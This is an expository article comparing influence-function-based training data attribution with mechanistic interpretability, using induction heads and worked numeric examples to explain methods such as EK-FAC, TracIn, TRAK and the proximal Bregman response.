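# Training data attribution and influence functions compared with explanations of a model's internal structure

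## Two questions about where a model's behaviour comes from

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. Structure-focused analysis, most of which is called mechanistic interpretability, explains the same behaviour by the components inside the model and the computation they carry out. Both deal mainly with neural networks, whose developers choose the data and the training procedure but do not write the rules that the finished system follows. When such a system does something unexpected, a developer may want to know what in the data led to it or what inside the network is producing it now, and these two questions require different experiments.

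The two fields developed largely separately. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that the fields share most of their techniques and differ mainly in what they attribute the output to. A third question, which words of the prompt mattered most to an answer, has its own literature, called feature attribution, and is outside this comparison of training data and internal structure.

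### How a language model learns

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or part of a word. What it computes depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, of which a large model has many billions. The training examples are passages of text. At each position in a passage the model predicts the next token, and the loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows:

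loss = −log p(next token | the tokens before it)

A model's loss on a token is about 0.69 if it gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over the training text.

It does so with the gradient, which lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. A training step moves each parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

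new θ = old θ − η × gradient of the loss

Here θ is the set of all the model's parameters, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. (Real training runs average the gradient over a batch of examples and usually rescale it, but the principle is the same.) Each example affects the model only through steps like this one, and all the steps change the same parameters. The finished model therefore has no record of which example changed which parameter, so tracing a behaviour back to its training data takes special methods.

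Test loss, which some papers call validation loss, is the model's loss on text not used in training. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved during training. Researchers can use checkpoints to examine the model as it was at step 5,000, for example, as well as at the end.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which contains several attention heads working in parallel, followed by a feed-forward block. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of interpretability research, describe the running vectors as a shared channel: every component reads from the channel and adds its own output to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the arithmetic of one layer is

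vector after the layer = vector before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

For each position in the text, an attention head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then brings in information from them in proportion to the weights. A feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately, so only the attention heads carry information between positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into probabilities for the next token.

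### The induction pattern

When token B follows token A in a text and A later appears again, trained language models tend to predict B. Researchers call the sequence A B ... A an induction pattern, and completing it is about the simplest thing a model does with its context. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat ...", which naturally continues with "sat on the mat". *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) also applies the term to longer repeats, counting any run of N tokens whose first N−1 tokens appear again.

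Olsson and colleagues stress that the rule holds whatever A and B are, so the model cannot be relying on which word usually follows which. The standard test rules this out by showing the model a string of random tokens twice in a row. Patterns learned from English text don't help the model predict the tokens on the first pass. On the second pass it can predict every token correctly, but only by copying from the first.

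Ordinary text contains a lot of repetition for a model to learn from. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) found that about 60% of tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus that many developers train on, had appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token stretch. That figure counts any repeated token, including common words such as "the". *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter count, including only tokens that complete a pair already seen in the same context, which is the A B ... A B case. It found 13.2 billion of them in 41.7 billion tokens of training text, or 31.7%.

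### Which training text taught the model to do this?

One way to find where a behaviour comes from is to search the training corpus for text that matches the model's output. Existing tools can do this across trillions of tokens, and they are good at finding passages that a model has memorised. They don't help with the induction pattern, because the model completes a string of 25 random tokens that almost certainly appears in no training document. Here the model learned a rule from its data, and the text it learned the rule from may not resemble its output.

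Researchers therefore usually define attribution by asking what would have happened otherwise. Take out some training examples, train again by the same procedure, and see how the loss on the test text has changed. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats this change as the natural ground truth for the field:

effect of removal = test loss after retraining without the examples − test loss of the original model

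A positive value means that the examples helped. When only one example is removed, the value is called the leave-one-out effect. Measuring it for every example would take one training run per example, which is infeasible for a language model. Much of the field consists of ways to avoid this retraining. The best known is the influence function, which uses gradients at the trained model to estimate how the loss would change if one example counted slightly more. Users of such methods never retrain the model, but the number still represents the outcome of a training run that nobody carried out.

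The phrase "train again" is ambiguous because training starts from random parameters and usually takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models. *MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes predicting how a learning algorithm would behave on average with different data from predicting how one specific model would have behaved. Someone investigating a deployed system presumably wants to know about that specific model, but a new run with fresh randomness gives evidence about the algorithm's average behaviour.

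Şahin and colleagues carried out the different training run for the induction pattern. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text with the same settings, but for one of them they left out the loss at every position where the right token completed an already-seen pair. That model still read those tokens as context but was not trained to predict them. They then tested both models on 1,000 strings of 25 random tokens. Each string was followed by its own first 24 tokens, and the model had to predict the 25th. At step 5,000, the ordinary model got 93.7% right and the altered model 13.3%. A third model, trained without the loss at the same number of randomly chosen positions, scored 93.5%, so the drop came from which positions were left out and not from the smaller amount of training signal.

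The altered model later recovered some of the ability. By the end of training its accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, a smaller gap than at step 5,000. It was also worse at predicting text in general. At step 5,000 its validation loss was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model, so it typically gave the right token a probability of about 2%, compared with 7%. The main comparison used one random seed per condition, although two further runs showed similar trends.

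This is a good answer to the question about training text, though an unusual one because it names no document. The model learned to copy from repetition, which was spread over nearly a third of all positions in the corpus. Removing whole documents could hardly have isolated this cause, since most documents that aren't very short contain some repetition. For the same reason, the leave-one-out effect of any single document on copying is probably tiny.

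### Which parts of the network do it, and how?

This question concerns a model that has finished training, so its parameters stay fixed. The experimenter runs the model on a repeated string, intervenes on one component during the computation, and observes how the prediction changes. The most common intervention is ablation, which removes or overwrites a component's activity.

A transformer's architecture limits which parts of the model could be responsible. To predict B at the second A, the model has to bring information forward from where B first appeared, and only attention heads can do that. Olsson and colleagues call the heads that do this induction heads. With the help of heads in earlier layers, induction heads find the token that followed A last time and make it more probable. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that they are ordinary attention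 heads that come to work this way during standard training.

Ablation gives evidence that induction heads matter. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of setting the output of all induction heads to zero on synthetic token sequences. Performance fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In a model with 3 billion parameters, it fell sharply but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads made little or no difference.

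How well such a result holds depends on what the model has to copy. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) ablated the heads that copy single tokens in the open model Llama-2-7b. The model could no longer copy nonsense, but it still copied lists of English words, because a different set of heads copies whole words by their meaning. When they asked it to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased. The separation between the two sets of heads was less clear-cut in another model, Pythia-6.9b. So the claim that the single-token heads do the copying is true of random tokens in some models, but only partly true of ordinary prose, where the second set of heads can also copy.

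An explanation of a model's internal structure is about the model as it is now, and predicts what it will output if someone disables a particular attention head. An explanation based on training data predicts what a model trained on different data would output. Either explanation can be correct even if the other is unknown.

### Where the two answers meet

Ablating an induction head in the final model shows that copying depends on the head at that checkpoint. It leaves open whether the model gained the ability because the head formed, and Barez and colleagues warn against inferring the second claim from the first. To test the claim about formation, Olsson and colleagues had to train models again, with an architecture changed so that induction heads could form more easily. Single-layer models, which ordinarily never become good at using earlier text to predict later text, then did so. The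 experiment changed the architecture and not the data, but like any test of a claim about origins, it required another training run.

Inferring a model's components from its training data is no safer than the reverse. Godey and Artzi trained pairs of models on the same text and gave one of each pair an extra output component that can point at an earlier position and copy the token found there. The models with the extra component copied repeated random strings better than the ordinary models but had fewer induction heads (4, compared with 13 to 15, on strings of 128 tokens). Someone who knew the training text and saw that a model copied well could not have predicted how many induction heads it had, so data and behaviour together do not settle the mechanism. The example is somewhat artificial because the experimenters deliberately built another route for copying, and it does not show that two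 ordinary models with the same design would differ as much.

The two questions are connected. When Şahin and colleagues removed the reward for copying, the inside of the model changed along with its behaviour. On repeated random strings, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 attention heads put more than 80% of their attention on the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, compared with one head in the altered model. The data shape the components, and the components produce the behaviour, but it is uncertain how much of this chain anyone can reconstruct from one end.

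Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, write that researchers can work out what a set of components computes but lack the tools to find those components' origins in the training corpus. Barez and colleagues criticise data attribution because, in its usual form, it credits a model's behaviour entirely to the training data and ignores the computation in between.

The issue is how much an answer to one question helps answer the other. Suppose a developer had reliably ranked every training document by its effect on the prediction of B. Would the ranking help the developer find the heads that do the copying, or work out how they do it? Would a complete account of those heads help the developer find the text that produced them?

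## What an influence function measures

An influence function replaces retraining with a derivative, which a researcher can calculate from the finished model and its training data.

Suppose each training example has a weight, normally 1, that multiplies its loss in the training total. A weight of 0 would remove the example, and a weight of 2 would count it twice. The influence of an example is the rate at which a target quantity changes as the example's weight rises from 1. The target quantity is usually the loss on a query, which is the test input the researcher wants to trace back to the training data. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) allows any differentiable function of the parameters as the target.

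When the target is a loss, a negative influence means that the example helps, because more weight on it would bring the loss down. Removing an example lowers its weight by 1, so

predicted effect of removal = −influence

Influence functions come from statistics. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) credits the idea to a 1972 memorandum by Jaeckel, who called it the infinitesimal jackknife, and to Hampel, who published it in 1974 as part of the theory of robust estimation. Around 1980, Cook and Weisberg made it a standard check on regression models, often with tiny datasets (24 observations and 10 parameters in one case). *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to neural networks.

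### From a zero gradient to a formula

Write ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on training example i, and suppose that training has found the parameters θ* at which the sum of these losses is lowest. No small change of the parameters can reduce the sum any further, so its gradient is zero. With ∇ for "gradient of", this condition is

∇ℓ₁(θ*) + ∇ℓ₂(θ*) + ... + ∇ℓₙ(θ*) = 0

The separate gradients are generally not zero. Each example pulls the parameters in its own direction, and at θ* the pulls cancel out.

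Now raise the weight of example m from 1 to 1 + ε. The pulls no longer cancel at θ*, and the lowest point moves to new parameters θ(ε), where

∇ℓ₁(θ(ε)) + ... + ∇ℓₙ(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓₘ(θ(ε)) = 0

Because this equation holds for every small ε, the derivative of its left side with respect to ε is also zero. As ε starts to grow from 0, the last term contributes ∇ℓₘ(θ*). Meanwhile the parameters move, and this changes the gradient of the original sum at a rate that depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of the sum's second derivatives. Setting the total of the two contributions to zero gives

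H × dθ/dε + ∇ℓₘ(θ*) = 0

and therefore

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ(θ*)

This is the influence of example m on the parameters themselves. To get its influence on a target quantity f, multiply by the gradient of f, as the chain rule requires:

influence of m on f = −∇f(θ*) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ(θ*)

The derivation requires H to have an inverse. Koh and Liang guaranteed this by assuming that the training loss is strictly convex, or shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. They also averaged the losses instead of summing them, which makes their scores n times larger. Removing an example then corresponds to a weight change of −1/n instead of −1, so the predicted effect is the same.

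The example's gradient, ∇ℓₘ, gives the direction and strength of its effect on the model's parameters during training. An example the model already predicts almost perfectly has a gradient close to zero, so it has little influence on anything. An outlier or a mislabelled example can have a large influence.

The inverse Hessian converts the pull into a change in the parameters. Where the loss curves steeply, even a small change would greatly increase the loss on the other examples, so the parameters hardly move. The same pull moves them much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang used this to attack an image classifier of which they trained only the last layer. They targeted each test image separately, and by changing one of the 1,800 training images too slightly for anyone to see, they flipped the classifier's answer on 335 of 591 test images. The changes pushed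 the training image in directions in which the rest of the data varied little.

Finally, the target's gradient, ∇f, picks out the part of the parameter change that affects the query. An example can shift the parameters a long way without changing the model's answer.

Koh and Liang tested whether the inverse Hessian mattered in practice by recalculating their scores without it for a simple classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training image of a 7 scored as helpful for a test image of a 7, and every 1 scored as harmful. With the inverse Hessian included, many of the 7s scored as harmful because the model treated them as quite unlike the test image.

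In another experiment, the researchers used influence scores to find a cause of errors that was not apparent from the model's parameters. They trained a logistic regression model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing most of the young children from the data so that three of the four who remained were readmissions. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. Each coefficient in logistic regression has a known meaning, but the one for being a child did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 coefficients were larger. When the researchers measured each training patient's influence on the prediction for one misjudged child, the four training children each had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next patient.

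### Three data points

A model with one parameter w is small enough to check by hand. Let the loss on a data point z be ½(w − z)², and let the training data be 1, 2 and 6. The total loss is lowest at the mean, so w = 3. Each of the three losses has a second derivative of 1, so the second derivative of the total loss, H, is 3.

Take as the query a test point at 4, where the loss is ½(3 − 4)² = 0.5 and the gradient is 3 − 4 = −1. The gradient for the training point 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. Then

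influence of 6 = −(−1) × (1/3) × (−3) = −1

The point 6 helps, and removing it should raise the test loss by 1. Retraining without it is easy here and gives the mean of 1 and 2, which is 1.5. The test loss there is ½(1.5 − 4)² = 3.125, and the true rise is 2.625.

The formula predicted the direction of the change correctly, but less than half its size. Part of the error comes from the Hessian. The formula predicts that w will fall from 3 to 2, but removing the point also removes its share of the curvature, so H drops from 3 to 2 and w falls to 1.5. The rest of the error comes from the curvature of the test loss. Even if w had fallen only to 2, the test loss would have risen by 1.5, rather than the 1 that a linear approximation gives.

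If each point is repeated 100 times, the mean is still 3, but H is 300, and one copy of 6 has an influence of −0.01. The predicted rise from removing that copy is 0.0100, and the true rise is about 0.0101. The prediction is closer because a derivative is reliable for small changes, and removing one point of 300 changes the dataset far less than removing one of three. A single passage is a far smaller share of a language model's training corpus, so this kind of error should be negligible. If the score for a passage is badly wrong, the likely reason is that neural networks break the assumptions behind the formula.

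The other two original points, 1 and 2, have influences of +2/3 and +1/3. Together with the −1 for the point 6, these must add up to zero, because raising every weight by the same proportion doesn't move the minimum of the training loss. A positive influence on the loss therefore shows only that the example pulls the parameters away from values that would lower the loss on this query, given everything else in the training set, and not that the example is bad data.

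### Why the Hessian of a large network has no usable inverse

The first obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. The number of operations needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width.

More computing power would not solve the remaining problems. The Hessian has eigenvectors, which are directions in parameter space along which the curvature can be treated separately. If hₖ is the curvature along direction k, and aₖ and bₖ are the components of the target's gradient and the example's gradient in that direction, then

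influence = −(a₁b₁/h₁ + a₂b₂/h₂ + ...)

Large networks have many directions in which the parameters can move without changing the loss. In those directions hₖ is zero, so dividing by it is impossible. Where hₖ is tiny, the division amplifies small errors in the gradients. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so some curvatures can be negative, and the gradient is not zero as the derivation assumed it was.

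Damping handles the small values by adding a constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal, which replaces every hₖ in the formula with hₖ + λ. With λ = 0.1, the factor 1/hₖ barely changes in a direction of curvature 10, going from 0.1 to 0.099, but in a direction of curvature 0.001 it drops from 1,000 to about 10. To avoid the negative values, researchers replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. This matrix is computed as if the network's outputs depended linearly on the parameters near θ*, and it has no negative curvatures.

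Both repairs change what the score measures. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty to the training loss that grows as the parameters move away from their trained values. Barez and colleagues work through the derivation for the damped Gauss-Newton version, which is the exact derivative of a milder experiment than retraining. The experiment starts from the finished model and puts a little extra weight on one example, while penalising any change in the model's outputs on the training data and any movement of the parameters. Its solution is called the proximal Bregman response function, and the formula works even if training never reached a minimum.

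The drawback is that the experiment stays close to the finished model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used this version in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* and expected it to miss the formation of complex circuits, the sets of components that produce a behaviour together. For the induction pattern, a damped score could show which passages would now make a model slightly better or worse at copying. It would probably not show which passages led the induction heads to form.

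The size of λ is also a choice. Grosse and colleagues set it to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. When λ is very large, the factors 1/(hₖ + λ) become nearly equal, so the ranking of examples depends only on how well their gradients line up with the target's gradient.

### EK-FAC

Even with damping, computing influence requires multiplying a gradient by the inverse of an enormous matrix. Multiplying the target's gradient by the inverse first saves a lot of work, because the researcher can then take the dot product of that one result with each training example's gradient. Koh and Liang did the multiplication iteratively, without writing out the matrix. This can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and must be repeated for every new query.

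Grosse and colleagues instead used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which simplifies the Gauss-Newton matrix in several steps. They fitted it once per model and reused it for every query, on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

1. It ignores curvature between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix for each layer.
2. It splits each block into two small matrices. The gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradient that arrives at its outputs. EK-FAC averages the inputs' products with one another in one matrix and does the same for the output gradients in the other. It then combines the two as if inputs and output gradients were statistically independent.
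3. It finds the eigenvectors of the two small matrices, which together give a set of directions for the whole block.
4. It measures the curvature along each of these directions afresh, as the average squared gradient. This is the eigenvalue correction, and it repairs some of the damage from the independence assumption.
5. It adds λ to each measured curvature and divides.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block would have a trillion entries. The two small matrices have a million each, and the corrected curvatures add another million. (The gradients in these averages come from tokens that the model samples from its own predictions, and not from the true next tokens. Only then do the averages estimate the Gauss-Newton matrix.)

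Grosse and colleagues compared the results with those of the milder experiment, which they ran by actual optimisation on several small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC matched the experiment about as well as the iterative method did, and was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. Kreer and colleagues object that fitting with more data would not remove the errors from splitting the matrix. They avoid the Hessian by estimating a covariance over nearby parameter settings. Barez and colleagues describe a less drastic remedy called ASTRA, which gets closer to the exact product by using EK-FAC as the starting point for an iterative calculation.

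Even with fast inversion, the gradients of the training examples still have to be computed. Doing this for an entire corpus would take as much computation as training the model, and a naive search would repeat it for each query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this work. One was to keep only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This filter can miss the more interesting cases, in which a passage matters without resembling the query, and it would be useless for queries that involve copying random strings. The other was to compress the gradients of many queries so that they fitted in memory together, then compute each training gradient once and compare it with all of them. This let them search at least 10 million passages, which was still a fraction of the corpus.

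They also calculated influence only through the feed-forward blocks and treated the attention parameters as fixed, reasoning that most of a transformer's parameters are in those blocks and that earlier work had located factual knowledge there. That may be reasonable for questions about facts, but it suits the induction pattern poorly because the scores leave out any change a passage makes to the weights of an attention head.

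### Cheaper scores from gradients

The simplest shortcut is to leave the Hessian out, or in mathematical terms to replace it with the identity matrix. What remains is the dot product of two gradients:

approximate influence = −∇f(θ*) · ∇ℓₘ(θ*)

If the gradients of the loss on a training example and on the query point in similar directions, a training step on the example also lowers the loss on the query. The dot product of the two gradients measures this similarity, but it ignores how much the change would raise the loss on the other training examples. Grosse and colleagues compared the dot product with EK-FAC, which approximately accounts for this effect. The highest-scoring passages from EK-FAC clearly shared words with the query, while those from the dot product had no noticeable connection to it.

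TracIn applies the dot product along the whole training run. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, started from the effect of one training step. If the step uses example m with learning rate η, then

change in query loss ≈ −η × ∇(query loss) · ∇ℓₘ

In a test of the approximation on a small digit classifier, the predicted and actual changes across individual steps had a correlation of 0.978. Adding up the changes over all the steps that used an example gives its total contribution. Most developers don't record every step, so the practical version adds up the dot products at a few saved checkpoints, each multiplied by the learning rate. A checkpoint from the middle of the run matched the step-by-step calculation better than the last one did, because the gradients shrink as the loss levels off.

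TracIn doesn't use a Hessian, so it doesn't need training to have reached a minimum. It divides the change in the query's loss during one training run among the training examples, whereas the influence function estimates how that loss would change if the examples' weights changed. If every step were recorded exactly, the TracIn contributions of all examples would add up to the total change in the query's loss between the start and the end of training. Influence scores at a minimum add up to zero, as they did for the three data points.

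All such scores share a weakness, which is that they favor examples with large gradients. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) cites an earlier finding that TracIn overestimates the influence of some outliers because their gradients are very large. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients removes this effect, but it also discards information about how strongly an example affects the model's parameters during training.

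TRAK keeps a substitute for the Hessian and shrinks the gradients instead. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, first approximate the network's output as a linear function of its parameters, which turns the problem into logistic regression with gradients as the inputs. They then multiply each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector φ. Random projection roughly preserves dot products, so the short vectors can stand in for the long ones. In the reduced space the curvature matrix is small enough to invert directly:

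score of example i = φ(query) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

Here Φ is the matrix of projected training gradients, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer on example i. A positive score means the example makes the query's correct answer more probable. The last factor brings an example's score close to zero once the model has learned that example. Park and colleagues note that the same estimate follows from an influence function with the Gauss-Newton matrix.

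Some attribution methods average their scores over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and set the smallest scores to zero. Averaging reduces the effect of random starting points and data order, but it also means the scores describe the training procedure more than any single finished model.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses what happens when TRAK randomly projects vectors from d dimensions down to k. Under the paper's assumptions, a data point's influence on itself shrinks roughly in proportion to k/d, but the bound on the scores of unrelated points shrinks only with the square root of k/d. At a hundredfold compression, self-influence could fall by a factor of 100 while the scores of unrelated points fall by a factor of only 10. If k is too small, TRAK may therefore fail to distinguish influential examples from irrelevant ones.

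### Adding up scores for groups

Researchers often care less about one passage than about a whole website, or everything that one annotator wrote. Derivatives add, so the influence of a group on a test loss is the sum of its members' influences:

influence of group = influence of first member + influence of second member + ...

The sum requires no new calculation, but it leaves out any interaction between the members. Park and colleagues observe that a first-order approximation is equivalent to assuming that effects add.

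An influence estimate can be nearly perfect for removing one copy of a repeated data point but far too low for removing all the copies. Each of the 100 copies of 6 has an influence of −0.01, so the predicted rise in test loss from removing all of them is 1. The true rise is 2.625, as before, because only the repeated points 1 and 2 remain.

Koh and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and built 1,700 groups in each, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training points. To make the approximation fail, they chose many of the groups to be as coherent as possible, for example by clustering similar points. The predicted sizes were often badly off. Yet the predictions ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, and usually underestimated the effect. (The exception was groups whose removal lowered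 the test loss.)

Much of the underestimate arises because the sum uses the curvature of the full dataset, including the group's own contribution. This also caused the error in the three-point example, where H fell from 3 to 2. Koh and colleagues found that correcting the Hessian for the missing group made the predictions much more accurate, but the correction requires a new inverse for each group. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) instead adds a second-order term to the approximation, which brought the predictions closer to the true effects in linear models.

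The error is largest when the members of a group are redundant. Suppose that 100 identical examples, each with the loss ½(w − 1)², are the only data that involve a parameter w, and that a weak penalty of ½w² pulls w towards zero. Training settles at w = 100/101, or about 0.990. Removing one example lowers w by about 0.0001, as the influence function predicts. The 100 predictions add up to a fall of about 0.01, but removing all 100 examples lowers w to zero, a fall about 100 times as large. Each example has a small score because the other 99 keep w almost unchanged when it is removed.

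The ranking of groups can also become less accurate in real data, because only some groups have substitutes elsewhere in the dataset. Koh and colleagues constructed cases in which the predicted and corrected effects had opposite signs. They were unsure why the rankings stayed so accurate on real data, and left open whether the rankings would also be accurate for neural networks.

Pruthi and colleagues count duplicated training examples as a reason to prefer TracIn, because it gives every copy a share of the credit for lowering the loss. Park and colleagues train each model on a random subset of the data, partly to handle duplicates, since each subset then includes only some of the copies.

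Examples of the induction pattern are probably extremely redundant. A trained model completes most repeats easily, so each one contributes only a small gradient, and billions of others provide the same training signal. Summing the influence scores of all the positions that Şahin and colleagues left out of the loss would probably have predicted a much smaller drop in copying than they found by retraining.

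## What an influence score predicts about retraining

The direct way to check an influence score is to retrain the model without the example and see whether the loss changes as predicted. It usually does for logistic regression, but for neural networks the predicted and actual changes are often only weakly correlated. Researchers have spent much of the time since 2020 working out why.

### Four assumptions that deep networks break

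The formula assumes that training has converged. If developers stop earlier and then resume training without one example, the model changes partly because the example is gone and partly because training has continued. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, measured the second effect on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, by training a classifier for two more passes through the data with every photograph included. The loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph.

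Influence functions also assume that the training loss has only one minimum, and the derivative tracks how that minimum moves when a training example's weight changes. A network with more parameters than training examples generally has many minima, and its starting point affects which one it reaches. A model retrained from scratch may therefore end up far from what the derivative at the old parameters predicts.

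If the training loss had a single minimum, training would reach the same parameters whatever the order of the data. The influence formula is derived for that case, so it gives a passage the same score whether the model trained on it in the first step or the last, even though order affects the result in a deep network.

Finally, the change must be small, which may not be true of removing a whole website.

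### The fragility results

To measure how much these failures matter in practice, Basu and colleagues compared influence scores with the results of retraining. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

In a tiny network that classified iris flowers, the correlation between influence scores and the actual effects of retraining was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more bowl-shaped. Without weight decay, it was 0.51. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On handwritten digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper network. On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15.

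In the same small digit network, correlations also varied across test images, from 0.38 to 0.92. Scores were more accurate for the most influential training examples than for examples with low scores.

These comparisons were fairly favorable to the formula, because the researchers mostly retrained briefly from the finished parameters instead of from scratch. They concluded that influence functions are fragile in deep learning. The original formula still has a poor reputation, and Barez and colleagues write that it performs poorly in practice.

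### The proximal Bregman response

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accepted that the scores fail to predict retraining and asked what they do predict. Starting from leave-one-out retraining, they turned it into the influence calculation through five changes:

1. Start from the finished model's parameters instead of the original starting point.
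2. Penalise movement away from those parameters, which is the effect of damping.
3. Replace the training loss with a penalty on changing the model's predictions, so that the finished model counts as fully trained even if it isn't.
4. Replace the resulting problem with a linear approximation.
5. Solve the linear problem approximately.

In neural networks, the first three changes accounted for most of the mismatch, as measured by how far each change moved the network's outputs. The last two usually had effects at least ten times smaller. In a two-layer transformer trained on a small text corpus, the third change had the largest effect.

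The experiment that results from the first three changes is the proximal Bregman response. With the losses summed, the response to removing example m is the θ that minimises

D₁(θ) + ... + Dₙ(θ) − ℓₘ(θ) + ½λ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here θˢ is the finished model's parameters. The last term keeps the parameters close to θˢ, and −ℓₘ pushes the model to do worse on the removed example. Each D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's output on a training example has moved:

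D = loss at new output − loss at old output − (gradient at old output) · (new output − old output)

For the squared loss ½(y − t)², this simplifies to ½(new output − old output)². The correct answer t no longer appears, so the first terms penalise all changes in the model's predictions, including those that would correct a mistake.

The earlier example with data points at 1, 2 and 6 shows how this differs from retraining. Suppose that training had stopped at w = 2 and not at the minimum, w = 3. Retraining to convergence on the points 1 and 2 gives w = 1.5, a fall of 0.5. But continuing to train on all three points would have raised w by 1, so the fall of 0.5 combines the effect of removing the point 6 with the effect of finishing the training. The proximal Bregman response treats w = 2 as the optimum. Without damping it minimises

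3 × ½(w − 2)² − ½(w − 6)²

which gives w = 0. This is the right direction, but training to convergence on 1 and 2 would never leave w below both of them. If training had converged at w = 3, the same calculation would give 1.5, in agreement with retraining.

To compare influence scores with each kind of experiment, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and recorded the change in test loss. The Spearman correlations for image classifiers trained on handwritten digits were:

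| Network | Retraining from the original starting point | Retraining from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, the individual numbers are rough, and random examples are a hard test because most have tiny effects. It is still clear that the scores approximate the proximal Bregman response fairly well but predict almost nothing about retraining from the original starting point.

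Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response, although people usually assume they predict the result of retraining without an example. They add that this response is good enough for many practical purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. That seems right, since a mislabelled example stands out by conflicting with the finished model's predictions. But this defence does not support the claim that a capability would be missing if a document had been left out of training. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses influence scores to weight data for steering a model's activations, is more careful about this and identifies the proximal Bregman response as the quantity it estimates.

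The list of changes also suggests a limit to what better Hessian approximations can achieve. More exact methods such as ASTRA reduce the error from the fifth change. In Basu and colleagues' iris networks, using the exact Hessian instead of an approximation improved the correlation with retraining only slightly. Bae and colleagues measured the fifth error with an iterative solver, so the improvement over a cruder method such as EK-FAC may be larger. But even an exact inverse Hessian would only bring the score closer to the proximal Bregman response, and would not reduce the gaps from the first three changes.

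### The linear datamodelling score

The effect of removing one example is often too small to measure reliably, so researchers now commonly test attribution methods on groups. The standard measure is the linear datamodelling score (LDS). To calculate it, they:

1. Choose a random subset of the training data to remove, such as 1% of it.
2. Predict the change in the query's loss by adding up the influences of the removed examples and reversing the sign.
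3. Retrain the model without the subset and record the actual change.
4. Repeat this for many subsets and calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual changes.
5. Average the correlations over all the queries.

The three-point example is small enough to do this by hand, with each point serving as one subset. The test point is at 4, and training has converged at w = 3:

| Point removed | Predicted change in test loss | Actual change |
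|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.667 | −0.500 |
| 2 | −0.333 | −0.375 |
| 6 | +1.000 | +2.625 |

LDS measures only how well the predicted ranking matches the actual one. It is 1 here because the points have the same order in both columns, even though the largest prediction is less than half the actual change.

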